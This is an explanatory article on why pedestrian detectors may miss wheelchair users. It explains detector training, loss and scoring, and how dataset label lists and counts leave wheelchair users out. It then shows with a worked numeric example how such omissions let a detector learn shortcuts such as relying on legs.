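# Missing wheelchair users and spurious correlations in pedestrian detection

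## How a pedestrian detector is trained and scored

A pedestrian detector is a learned program that draws boxes or outlines around people in camera images or other sensor data and gives each one a confidence score. Developers collect street images in which annotators have drawn a box around every person, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its boxes resemble theirs. If those images contain no wheelchair users, meaning people who travel in a manual or powered wheelchair, including those pushed by someone else, then everyone labeled "pedestrian" is standing or walking, and the finished detector may fail to mark a wheelchair user at a crossing as a person. The missing wheelchair users are a coverage gap, which is a kind of case that occurs where the system operates but is absent or nearly absent from its training or test data. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) introduced *PMMA*,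 a dataset that separates users of mobility aids (wheelchairs, walkers, crutches, canes) from other pedestrians, and observed that few public datasets do this. The gap is therefore hard to measure.

### From a street image to a set of boxes

Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, but its steps are easy to follow one at a time, and it was still among the three best of the seven detectors that Liu and colleagues compared. The figures here come from *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) and *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015), which describes the earlier design that Faster R-CNN built on.

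An example image of 1000 by 600 pixels shows four people on foot and one wheelchair user. A convolutional neural network, a stack of small learned filters that slide across the image, turns the pixels into a coarse grid of about 60 by 40 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers, called features, that depend on patterns in the surrounding part of the image. The network learns these features during training instead of having a developer choose them.

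At every cell, the program places nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes (square, tall and wide), which makes roughly 20,000 candidates for the image. A small network gives each candidate a score for how likely it is to contain an object of any kind, along with four corrections that shift and resize the box. The program discards near-copies, which leaves about 2,000 candidates, and passes on those with the highest scores (300 in Ren and colleagues' main tests). The reference shapes include squares, so they do not rule out a seated person. Whether the program keeps a candidate on the wheelchair user depends on the learned scores.

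A classifier then uses the features inside each surviving candidate to compute a probability for every object class and for a catch-all "background" class. These probabilities sum to one. In a detector with a single object class, a candidate on the wheelchair user might get 0.35 for "pedestrian" and 0.65 for "background", with no third class for an unfamiliar kind of person. The pedestrian probability becomes the box's confidence, and the program drops every box below a confidence threshold chosen by the developer. A threshold of 0.5 removes the box on the wheelchair user, while lowering it to 0.3 keeps that box along with other low-confidence boxes, some of which will be on signposts and shadows.

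Several boxes usually remain on the same person, and non-maximum suppression removes the extras. It keeps the most confident box, deletes any other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next most confident box. It can also delete a correct box when two people overlap heavily in the image, as a wheelchair user and the person pushing the chair often do.

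Current detectors rearrange these steps. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds: two-stage designs like the one above; single-stage designs such as the YOLO family; transformer-based designs of the DETR family, which need no duplicate removal; and open-vocabulary detectors, which find classes that a user names in text. These categories increasingly overlap. For example, the September 2026 revision of *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota, 2025) describes a YOLO27 whose small versions are convolutional and whose larger ones use a transformer decoder.

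### Training and the background class

Pedestrian detectors are seldom trained from scratch. Liu and colleagues, for instance, took detectors already trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and trained them further on their own images. COCO may include wheelchair users, so a detector may have been trained on some examples of them even if the street images contain none.

To compare its candidates with the annotators' boxes, the training program needs a measure of overlap. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

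$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(A\cap B)}{\mathrm{area}(A\cup B)}$$

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If two boxes are each 50 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall, and one is shifted sideways by 10 pixels, they share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so their IoU is about 0.67.

In Ren and colleagues' scheme a candidate counts as positive if its IoU with some labelled box exceeds 0.7, or if it is the best candidate available for that box. It counts as negative if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3. Candidates in between play no part. The program then computes a loss, a single number for how far its output lies from the labels:

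$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in P\cup Q} S_i+\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{i\in P} B_i$$

$P$ is the set of positive candidates and $Q$ the set of negative ones. The score penalty $S_i$ for candidate $i$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, which is "object" for a positive candidate and "no object" for a negative one. $B_i$ is the penalty for a badly placed box, and the second sum leaves out the negatives because they have no correct box. The constants $N$, $M$ and $\lambda$ balance the two sums. Each training step calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would alter the loss, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. The next step uses the next image. Ren and colleagues took 80,000 such steps on one dataset. Developers also vary the images, for example by mirroring them left to right, but mirroring and cropping can't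 turn a walking person into a seated one.

Annotators draw boxes only around objects, and the training program treats any region that does not overlap a labelled box enough as a negative example. Yang, Liang and Carin (2020) pointed out in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* that the standard loss rests on the assumption that a region without a box contains no object. Suppose a wheelchair user appears in a training image but the annotators drew no box, and the half-trained detector gives the region a pedestrian probability of 0.9. The region is labelled "background", to which the detector gave a probability of 0.1, so the loss is $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.3. If the detector had given the region a pedestrian probability of 0.1, the loss would have been about 0.1. Training therefore adjusts the weights to lower the score of a person the detector had found.

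Wheelchair users can be "missing from the training data" because they appear in no image or because they appear without a label. Only unlabelled examples directly train the detector to treat wheelchair users as background. If no image contains a wheelchair user, no loss from such examples pushes the detector's scores up or down, and the score it later gives a wheelchair user depends on what it learned from people on foot and from everything else in the street.

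Other detector designs also treat unlabelled objects as background. *Self-supervised Robust Object Detectors from Partially Labelled Datasets* (2020) describes a resulting conflict in YOLO, where an unlabelled object receives an "object" target of zero while labelled objects of the same category train the model to do the opposite. DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), makes a fixed number of predictions, matches each labelled box to exactly one of them, and trains the rest to predict "no object". Training also typically involves many more negatives than positives. The training set in *In Teacher We Trust* (2016), a study of compact pedestrian detectors, had 31,129 positive image patches and 748,139 negative ones, or about 24 negatives for each positive.

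*Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (Wu, Bodla and colleagues, 2018) measured how much harm missing labels do. The researchers deleted 30% of the boxes from the training part of PASCAL VOC, a dataset of 20 everyday object classes, and trained Faster R-CNN on what remained. Its accuracy on a 100-point scale (mean average precision, explained below) fell from 81.3 to 76.8. In a control run, they deleted the same share of boxes but left the affected regions out of training instead of treating them as background, and accuracy fell only to 79.3. So about 2 of the 4.5 points lost came from having fewer examples, and 2.5 came from training the detector to treat unlabelled objects as background. This fits with Yang and colleagues' finding that, for the same number of labelled objects, fewer images with complete labels gave a better detector than more images with partial ones.

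Wu and colleagues consider their detector fairly robust because it lost under 5 points of accuracy when 30% of its labels were removed. The result is less reassuring for wheelchair users, for two reasons. First, the detector still ranked unlabelled objects above true background, but its confidence in correct boxes fell, so a fixed confidence threshold would discard more of them than the accuracy figure suggests. Second, the labels were removed at random, so every kind of object kept most of its labelled examples, which counteracted what the detector wrongly learned from the unlabelled ones. If annotators leave out wheelchair users as a group, only labelled examples of people on foot can counteract this error, and neither experiment tested that case.

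### Training, validation and test sets

Developers divide their labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the detector's weights, and the validation set to make other choices, such as when to stop training, which version to keep and where to set the confidence threshold. They should use the test set only for the final score, because tuning a detector on the test images makes its score misleadingly high. For the Caltech Pedestrian Dataset, which consists of video filmed from a moving car, *In Teacher We Trust* follows the standard practice of training on the first five sequences, validating on the sixth and testing on the last five.

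Training and test sets can contain different frames but show much the same content. In PMMA, one of the three recordings supplies frames to all three parts of the dataset, and Liu and colleagues filmed every recording in the same car park on the same day, with students acting as users of mobility aids. A test set drawn from the same footage as the training set measures how well the detector works on new frames, but it can't test the detector on anything missing from that footage.

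### Scoring

A predicted box is correct, in the usual protocol for pedestrians, if its IoU with a labelled box exceeds 0.5. Each labelled person can match only one prediction; *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), a benchmark from European city streets, counts any further box on the same person as a false alarm. Benchmarks also mark ignore regions, labelled areas where the scoring rules count neither a detection nor a miss. With $TP$ for correct boxes, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for labelled people without a correct box:

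$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{miss rate}=1-\text{recall}$$

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled people that it finds. In this example with invented numbers, the detector outputs six boxes for the earlier image with five people. The boxes are listed here from most to least confident.

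| Box | Confidence | What it covers | IoU | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Person A, on foot | 0.85 | Correct | 1/1 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 0.90 | Person B, on foot | 0.78 | Correct | 2/2 | 2/5 |
| 3 | 0.80 | A post box | 0 | False alarm | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 4 | 0.70 | Person C, on foot | 0.66 | Correct | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| 5 | 0.45 | Head and torso of the wheelchair user | 0.36 | False alarm | 3/5 | 3/5 |
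| 6 | 0.35 | Person D, half hidden by a car | 0.60 | Correct | 4/6 | 4/5 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first four boxes remain. Three are correct, so precision is 3/4, or 0.75. The detector has found three of five people, so recall is 0.60 and the miss rate is 0.40. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 keeps all six boxes. Precision drops to 4/6, about 0.67, while recall rises to 0.80.

The wheelchair user counts as missed at both thresholds, although box 5 lies on that person. The annotator's box encloses person and chair together and measures 80 by 120 pixels, while the detector's box, 50 by 70, covers only the upper body. The overlap is 3,500 pixels out of 9,600. A miss in a benchmark can therefore mean that the detector produced no box, that it produced one with too little confidence, or that its box covered a different area from the annotator's. A recall figure does not distinguish between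 these failures.

Average precision (AP) does not depend on a single threshold. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls. In the example, each correct box adds a fifth to recall, so AP is $0.2\times(1+1+0.75+0.67)$, about 0.68, or 68 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over object classes, and often over stricter IoU requirements. The YOLOX detector in PMMA scored 69.5 at an IoU of 0.5 and 61.9 at the stricter 0.75.

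Pedestrian benchmarks often plot miss rate against false alarms per image instead. *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) explains that the log-average miss rate summarises this curve by averaging the miss rate at nine points between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. A lower value is better. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) describes 0.1 false alarms per image, or one in every ten images, as a reasonable working point for a real system.

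All these scores combine results for everyone in the test set. If the labels identify the members of a subgroup, meaning a part of the data that shares a describable property, a tester can also compute recall for that subgroup alone. At the lower threshold in the example, recall is 4/4 for people on foot and 0/1 for wheelchair users. Precision is harder to split by subgroup, because a false alarm on a post box belongs to neither group.

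### What a vehicle does with the boxes

In a vehicle, other programs use the detector's boxes. A tracker links boxes from successive frames into a path for each person; Liu and colleagues ran three trackers on their detectors' output. A prediction program estimates where each tracked person will be over the next few seconds, and a planning program compares those positions with the car's route to determine whether to brake or steer. If the detector never draws a box around a wheelchair user, the tracker has no path for that person to pass on, unless another sensor supplies one.

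## Which people are missing from pedestrian datasets

A driving dataset may contain no wheelchair users because none passed the camera. Or it may contain wheelchair users whom the annotators left unmarked, put in another class, or labelled in a way that excludes them from the benchmark's scoring. All four are coverage gaps, but they affect training differently, so a developer needs to know which kind a dataset has in order to repair it.

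### Four ways to leave someone out

Wheelchair users who appear in the images without a box train the detector to treat them as background, while those who are absent have no direct effect on its scores. Even in datasets about disability, annotators leave some people unboxed. For *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, Sharma, Hade and Tian (2022) collected 2,000 images and sorted the pedestrians in them by age and visible disability. They drew no boxes around small background figures whose category they couldn't recognise, because they thought wrong labels would mislead a detector, but missing boxes can mislead it too.

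A third possibility is a box with a different class, such as "rider" or "stroller". Suppose a detector chooses between pedestrian, rider and background, and gives a wheelchair user probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. If the label is "rider", the loss is $-\ln 0.15$, about 1.9, and training lowers the pedestrian probability. The vehicle would still detect the person, but the program that predicts movement may expect the wrong speed. According to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, moving pedestrians average 1.3 metres per second and moving bicycles 4. If the program assumed cycling speed for someone travelling at walking pace, it would predict that they travel about three times as far as they actually do. And if the developer trains a detector on pedestrian boxes alone, a "rider" label has the same effect as no label.

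Finally, annotators may label a wheelchair user correctly, but the benchmark's organisers may then exclude the label, either by marking an ignore region or by leaving the class off the scored list. The effect on the detector depends on the training code. If the code skips that part of the image when it computes the loss, the detector learns nothing from the person. If the code only deletes the labels of unscored classes, it trains the detector to treat the person as background.

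### Where wheelchair users fit in the label lists

Whether a wheelchair user counts as a "pedestrian" depends on the definition that annotators follow. In *Private Docs Introduction*, from the labelling contractor Scale AI, the standard pedestrian class includes both sitting and standing people. The annotation guide for *Mixed Signals* (2025), a driving dataset, defines pedestrians as people travelling on foot, and its personal mobility class names scooters, hoverboards and segways. An annotator who followed that guide literally would have no obvious class for a wheelchair user.

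KITTI, recorded in and around Karlsruhe and released in 2012, raises the same difficulty. Voxel51's *Step 4*, a tutorial from a maker of dataset software, lists KITTI's classes as car, van, truck, pedestrian, sitting person, cyclist, tram and miscellaneous. A wheelchair user is seated but also travelling along the street, so an annotator could reasonably choose "sitting person", "pedestrian" or even "miscellaneous". A developer who trains only on the pedestrian boxes would exclude any wheelchair users labelled "sitting person" or "miscellaneous".

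CityPersons, which adds person boxes to the street images of the earlier Cityscapes dataset, has a similar split. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023) lists its classes as pedestrians, riders, sitting persons and people in unusual postures. The original Cityscapes labels are outlines instead of boxes, and the difficulty there is deciding what to include in a person's outline. *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) notes that Cityscapes annotators include a carried bag but put strollers and suitcases in a generic background category. COCO leaves bags out of the person's outline. Neither convention specifies whether a wheelchair counts as part of the person using it. This affects scoring because a box around the upper body alone can fail to match a box around both person and chair.

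EuroCity Persons and BDD100K, a large collection of American driving video, both separate pedestrians from riders. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) lists only four classes for Waymo Open, in a comparison limited to datasets that label at least cars, pedestrians and bicycles. A wheelchair user in Waymo Open therefore either shares a class with others or has no label.

nuScenes has 23 classes, and one of them is for wheelchairs. Its full name in the label files is "human.pedestrian.wheelchair", so the dataset's creators filed wheelchair users as a kind of pedestrian. For the detection benchmark, however, they reduced the 23 classes to ten by merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. The table combines their mapping with the box counts in the *data card nuScenes*, a third party's summary of the labels.

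| nuScenes class | Boxes | Class in the detection benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | Pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | Pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | None |
| Police officer | 727 | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair | 503 | None |
| Personal mobility device | 395 | None |

Rarity doesn't fully explain why wheelchair users were removed. Construction workers, children and police officers also have fewer than 10,000 boxes each, but the creators kept them by merging them with adults. They could have done the same with wheelchair users, whom their label files already place under "pedestrian". The supplement gives no other reason for the removal. Presumably the creators thought a police officer looked more like other pedestrians than a wheelchair user did. That is a sensible way to build a visually uniform class but a poor choice if the aim is to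 find everyone on the road.

The researchers deleted all measurements inside bicycle racks before training a detector that works on lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), because annotators had not labelled the individual bicycles and the scoring rules ignore the racks. This kept unlabelled bicycles from serving as examples of background. The supplement describes no equivalent step for wheelchair users. A developer who trains on the ten benchmark classes without adding one would teach the detector to treat the wheelchair users in 503 labelled boxes as background.

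### How many wheelchair users the datasets contain

Finding out whether a dataset includes wheelchair users requires counting them, because its class list shows only which label they could receive. Fernández Llorca and colleagues took people whom the original annotators had already boxed in six datasets and recorded attributes including each person's means of transport. They used only boxes of more than 6,000 pixels (55 by 110, for example), because attributes are hard to judge in smaller ones. In the table below, the sample sizes are the researchers' targets. The numbers of people in the last column are approximate because they are those targets multiplied by the reported percentages.

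| Dataset | People in sample | Share using wheelchairs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | 6,000 | 0% | 0 |
| CityPersons | 6,000 | 0.05% | 3 |
| EuroCity Persons | 42,000 | 0.09% | 38 |
| BDD100K | 10,000 | 0.08% | 8 |
| nuImages | 25,000 | 0.04% | 10 |

About 59 of the 90,000 people are wheelchair users, or one in 1,500. Tsinghua-Daimler contains no wheelchair users, which is unsurprising because it is a dataset of cyclists in Beijing. nuImages is a companion to nuScenes with 93,000 separate images, and its original labels already include a wheelchair attribute.

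KITTI's count of zero wheelchair users could be due to chance. At the rate in EuroCity Persons, a sample of 1,000 people would contain about one wheelchair user, and could easily contain none. The researchers also marked means of transport as unknown for 2% to 6% of people in each dataset. In EuroCity Persons, these unknowns outnumber the identified wheelchair users by about 65 to one, so the percentages could change a good deal if even a few of them were wheelchair users. And because the researchers worked from existing bounding boxes, they couldn't count wheelchair users whom the original annotators had left unmarked.

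The 503 wheelchair boxes in nuScenes are 0.04% of all its boxes, including those for cars and traffic cones, and about 0.23% of the boxes in the seven human classes above. The 0.23% share is higher than that of any dataset in the second table, but nuScenes consists of video, so many boxes can show the same person. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and the annotators labelled two frames per second, so one wheelchair user who stays in range for a whole scene produces 40 boxes. The 503 boxes could come from as few as 13 people, so a detector trained on them learns from many nearly identical views of a few wheelchairs.

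These figures show that a detector has very few labelled examples of wheelchair users to learn from. They do not show that the datasets under-record wheelchair users relative to the streets where the cars drove. Showing that would require an independent count of wheelchair users on those streets.

### Two claims that go too far

*X-World* (Zhang et al.) says that people with disabilities are "entirely absent" from large datasets, citing Caltech, CityPersons and Cityscapes. The later count contradicts this for CityPersons and also for Cityscapes, since the two share their images. The paper also lists nuScenes among existing benchmarks, and nuScenes already had a wheelchair class. Elsewhere, the paper describes people with disabilities as "poorly represented", which fits the evidence.

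PMMA (Liu et al.) states that the labels in KITTI, Waymo Open, nuScenes, Cityscapes and two other driving datasets do not distinguish pedestrians who use mobility aids from those who don't. This agrees with the class lists of KITTI and Waymo Open but is wrong about nuScenes, which has a wheelchair class. The claim would be right about the nuScenes detection benchmark, which drops that class. It would also be right about other mobility aids, since nuScenes has no class for users of canes, crutches or walkers. Those people are probably among its 208,240 adults, and counting them would require looking at the images again.

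nuScenes contains several hundred labelled boxes of wheelchair users that its benchmark discards. A developer could restore them to the pedestrian class with almost no effort and without collecting new images. The benefit might be small because the boxes show so few people, but the detector would at least no longer be trained to treat those people as background.

### Why the gap arises

Wheelchair users make up a small part of street traffic, and the situations in which a detector most needs to find them are rarer still. Zhang and colleagues call this rarity compounding. Wheelchair users and night crossings in poor visibility are each uncommon, and a recording may never contain the two together. In nuScenes, about 11.6% of labelled frames show night scenes and 19.4% show rain. If the dataset's 503 boxes of wheelchair users were spread evenly over all conditions, about 58 would be from the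 night and about 11 from rainy nights. Eleven boxes would cover one person for less than six seconds. These estimates are optimistic, because night scenes in nuScenes contain few objects of any kind.

A dataset's recording plan can exclude some combinations of people and conditions. KITTI and CityPersons contain only dry daytime scenes, so neither can show a wheelchair user at night. nuScenes covers two districts of Boston and three of Singapore, and it includes only the wheelchair users who happened to be outdoors there when its two recording cars drove past.

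Selecting scenes by hand helps only if the selectors look for wheelchair users. The nuScenes team chose 1,000 scenes from 15 hours of driving, favouring busy intersections, dangerous situations and rare classes, and gave ambulances and animals as examples of the rare classes. Selecting scenes this way can add animals to a dataset without adding any wheelchair users.

Deliberately seeking out people with mobility aids doesn't remove the imbalance either. For *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction*, Ni, Kühnel and Jiang (2025) set out to record people with mobility aids, or with burdens such as luggage or strollers, at an intersection. They mounted eight thermal cameras there and recorded by day and night in all four seasons. In the 11,196 images they labelled, people without mobility restrictions still far outnumbered the rest.

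Inaccessible streets probably also help keep wheelchair users out of pedestrian datasets. Ni and colleagues name green phases that are too short for people with mobility restrictions as one of the most common barriers at intersections, and someone who can't cross in time has good reason to go another way. Usable kerb ramps matter just as much. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2019 incident in Pittsburgh in which a delivery robot waiting on a ramp kept a wheelchair user from getting onto the pavement, leaving her in the road in moving traffic. If wheelchair users avoid such places, a car recording there will rarely film them, and the dataset will make it look as if nobody in a wheelchair needs to cross there. This is an inference, since neither group measured how often wheelchair users avoid a street or compared recordings from accessible and inaccessible streets.

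Cost and privacy also make it hard to fill this gap deliberately. According to Zhang and colleagues, studies that recruit people with specific disabilities are expensive to coordinate, and researchers rarely share the resulting data because of privacy concerns. Much of the earlier work therefore took place in small indoor settings. One indoor dataset of mobility-aid users, with more than 17,000 images, uses depth measurements partly to protect the privacy of the people in it. Ni and colleagues similarly chose heat-sensing cameras because faces are hard to recognise in the images. Liu and colleagues mention another dataset, of wheelchair and cane users, that was never made public. Anonymous street recording requires no recruitment, but the number of wheelchair users it captures depends on chance.

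Dataset creators control the label list more directly than the other causes. They usually write it before annotation starts, with the common cases in mind, and "pedestrian" ordinarily means someone who walks. Fernández Llorca and colleagues had to settle whether seated people count as pedestrians when they wrote instructions for their own annotators, and they answered yes. Asking so late can leave many people unclassified. The six datasets contained 507,049 boxes around people, but only 107,856 exceeded the researchers' size limit. The distinction might still be visible in some of the smaller boxes, but the researchers did not attempt it for nearly four-fifths of the labelled people.

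## How an omission turns into a feature the detector relies on

A detector trained without any wheelchair users will probably still detect them if its score depends mainly on heads and torsos, but will probably miss them if the score depends on something that only people on foot have, such as the outline of two straight or striding legs under an upright body. Both kinds of detector could have the same average precision on street images that contain only people on foot.

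### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

An incidental feature is a property that accompanies a label in the data but isn't part of what the label means. A spurious correlation is a link between a label and an incidental feature that holds in the training data but not in every case where the detector is used. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation, so it works on data like the training set but not beyond it. Because a shortcut is a property of the detector rather than the dataset, finding a spurious correlation in a dataset doesn't prove that a detector trained on it uses the shortcut.

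*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by how well they generalise. Of the rules that give the right answers on the training images, only some also work on new images from the same source, and fewer still keep working when conditions change. Shortcuts are the rules that work on those new images but fail under changed conditions. To demonstrate this, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network classified new images of this kind well but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned their positions, and nothing in the training images indicated that it was meant to use shape.

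*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses a wider definition, under which a correlation is spurious whenever the feature is irrelevant to the task, even if feature and label always occur together. It also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that selective data collection creates. The link between legs and pedestrians has both origins. Most people on a street are on foot, and a dataset that leaves out wheelchair users contains only people on foot. If one person in 1,500 uses a wheelchair, the rate that Fernández Llorca and colleagues found in their samples, the omission raises the share of people not using one only from 99.93% to 100%, but it removes the examples that most clearly contradict a rule requiring legs.

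This problem differs from class imbalance, label error and domain shift, though it can occur with any of them. Class imbalance means that some labels are much rarer than others. In pedestrian detection, background regions far outnumber people, but balancing the two labels would still leave every pedestrian in the data on foot. Label error means that annotators mislabeled something or left it unlabeled, but a dataset without wheelchair users can have perfect labels. Domain shift means that the images in use differ from the training images, for example because of a new camera or city. It can lower accuracy without any shortcut, as when heavy rain blurs everyone equally. Domain shift still overlaps with the problem of missing wheelchair users, because wheelchair users who appear only after training are themselves a change in the data, and the survey identifies such changes as a main reason shortcuts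 stop working.

Legs are a hard case for these definitions because they are part of most pedestrians' bodies. Whether they are relevant depends on the task, and Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that people, not the data, define the task. If the task is to find people travelling on foot, which is how the annotation guide for Mixed Signals defines pedestrians, walking legs are relevant and a detector that leaves out wheelchair users is correct. If the task is to find everyone a car must not hit, walking legs are incidental. They are still good evidence of a person, and a detector can rightly use them as long as it can also detect people without them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar confusion with texture. Standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Skin texture is a real attribute of elephants,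 but the networks rely on it so heavily that the cat's shape hardly affects their answers.

A zebra crossing is useful context for detecting pedestrians. People are more likely to be on the crossing than in the traffic lane 50 metres away, so a detector that scores an ambiguous shape slightly higher on the crossing will be right more often. The detector is using the crossing as a shortcut if it misses people who cross elsewhere or draws boxes on an empty crossing. Experiments are needed to determine how much a given detector depends on context.

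Adding the missing images of wheelchair users can lead a detector to rely on the wheelchair rather than the person. Suppose a developer adds several hundred correctly labelled images, and every wheelchair in them is occupied. A wheelchair then predicts "pedestrian" perfectly in the training data, so the detector may mark an empty one outside a hospital as a person. Images of empty wheelchairs labelled as background would supply counterexamples.

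### Why an omission permits a shortcut

The argument from a missing group to a shortcut has four premises:

1. Every pedestrian in the training images has the incidental feature, here the leg outline of someone standing or walking.
2. Several decision rules therefore fit the images equally well, including one that needs legs and one that does not.
3. The network's design and the training procedure determine which of these rules the detector ends up with.
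4. No training image raises the loss of a detector that has the wrong rule.

A detector trained on data without wheelchair users can learn to rely on legs to recognize pedestrians, though it won't necessarily do so. If it does, a test set that also lacks wheelchair users will not reveal the problem.

Not every pedestrian in real street images has visible legs. Parked cars hide the lower bodies of many people whom annotators box anyway, so the data includes pedestrians with only a head and torso showing. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the incidental ones. Cars hide legs more often than heads, so legs, the incidental feature here, may well be noisier than heads. Pre-training on everyday scenes, some of which show people sitting down, should also make the detector less reliant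 on legs.

Images of cyclists probably make the problem worse. If a developer trains only on the pedestrian boxes in EuroCity Persons or BDD100K, the cyclists in those datasets are treated as background, and training lowers their scores. Because cyclists and wheelchair users are both seated above wheels, this could also lower the scores of wheelchair users, even if no image contains one. This is an inference from how the labels work, and the size of the effect would have to be measured.

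### An example with two signals

The choice between rules is easier to follow in a detector so small that one can work out its weights by hand. It computes two signals for each candidate box. The head-and-torso signal $x_1$ is $+1$ if that outline is present and $-1$ if it is not. The leg signal $x_2$ is $+2$ or $-2$, because in these imaginary images legs stand out more. A walker therefore has signals $(1, 2)$, background has $(-1, -2)$ and a wheelchair user has $(1, -2)$. The detector multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results:

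$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

A positive score $s$ means "pedestrian" and a negative one "background".

Suppose the training images contain only walkers and background, and the developer requires a margin of 1, meaning a score of at least 1 for every walker and at most $-1$ for all background. Both requirements reduce to $w_1 + 2w_2 \ge 1$. The weights $(1, 0)$ meet this condition using only the head and torso, and $(0, 0.5)$ meet it using only the legs. Countless mixtures also meet it, so the training data alone can't determine which weights to use.

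A common way to choose is to take the smallest weights, measured by $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. Training by gradient descent, the step-by-step lowering of the loss, has a similar tendency: for a linear detector on data that a linear rule can separate, it approaches the direction of the smallest weights if it runs long enough. Here the smallest weights are 0.2 and 0.4. Their squares add up to 0.2, compared with 0.25 for the legs-only rule and 1 for the head-and-torso rule. A wheelchair user then scores

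$$0.2\times 1 + 0.4\times(-2) = 0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$$

and the detector calls that person background.

The result depends on legs being the stronger signal. If the head-and-torso signal were $\pm 2$ and the leg signal $\pm 1$, the smallest weights would be 0.4 and 0.2, and the wheelchair user would score $0.8 - 0.2 = +0.6$. Wheelchair users are missing from the training set in both versions, but only the detector trained with the stronger leg signal fails to detect them.

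Including wheelchair users as positive examples introduces a second condition, $w_1 - 2w_2 \ge 1$. Together the two conditions require $w_1 \ge 1$, and the smallest solution is $(1, 0)$. If the wheelchair users appear without boxes, they count as background, the second condition becomes $2w_2 - w_1 \ge 1$, and the smallest solution is $(0, 0.5)$.

| Training examples | Head-and-torso weight | Leg weight | Walker's score | Wheelchair user's score |
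|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkers and background | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 |
| The same, plus wheelchair users labelled "pedestrian" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus wheelchair users without labels | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

The repair can produce false alarms on empty wheelchairs if the detector also has a signal for wheelchairs. Suppose this third signal is 3 when a wheelchair is visible and 0 otherwise, and every wheelchair in the training images is occupied and correctly labelled. The smallest weights are now about 0.41 for head and torso, 0.30 for legs and 0.39 for the wheelchair. The wheelchair user scores 1, as intended. An empty wheelchair, with no head and torso or legs, scores about $-0.41 - 0.59 + 1.18 = 0.18$, so the detector marks it as a pedestrian.

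In the margin calculation, a single labelled wheelchair user brings the leg weight down to zero, because the margin applies to every example, however rare. But detectors usually learn by lowering an average loss, to which a rare group contributes little. The logistic loss of one example is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the score if the example is a pedestrian and minus the score if it is background. The magnitude of this loss's derivative with respect to the leg weight is $2/(1+e^{m})$.

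At the weights 0.2 and 0.4, each walker and each piece of background has $m = 1$ and pulls the leg weight up with a strength of 0.54. A wheelchair user labelled as a pedestrian has $m = -0.6$ and pulls it down with a strength of 1.29, more than twice as hard. But if wheelchair users make up 0.1% of the examples, they contribute only about 0.0013 ($0.001 \times 1.29$) to the average pull, while the other examples contribute about 0.54, roughly 400 times as much. At these weights, wheelchair users would have to make up 29% of the examples to balance the rest.

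The imbalance shrinks during training because examples with high margins affect the weights less and less, while badly misclassified ones keep nearly their full effect. When wheelchair users make up 0.1% of the examples, the leg weight stops growing once walkers score about 7, a confidence of about 0.999. If a developer stops training before that point, the detector fails on wheelchair users even though the training set includes some, all correctly labeled. One possible remedy is to give rare examples more weight in the average loss.

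### Why training often favours the incidental feature

In the example, training favoured the leg rule because the leg signal was stronger. Researchers can't list the candidate rules in a real network with millions of weights, but they can train the same network many times and compare the results. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The researchers trained an image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting weights. The 50 networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions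 of the test photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the original photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

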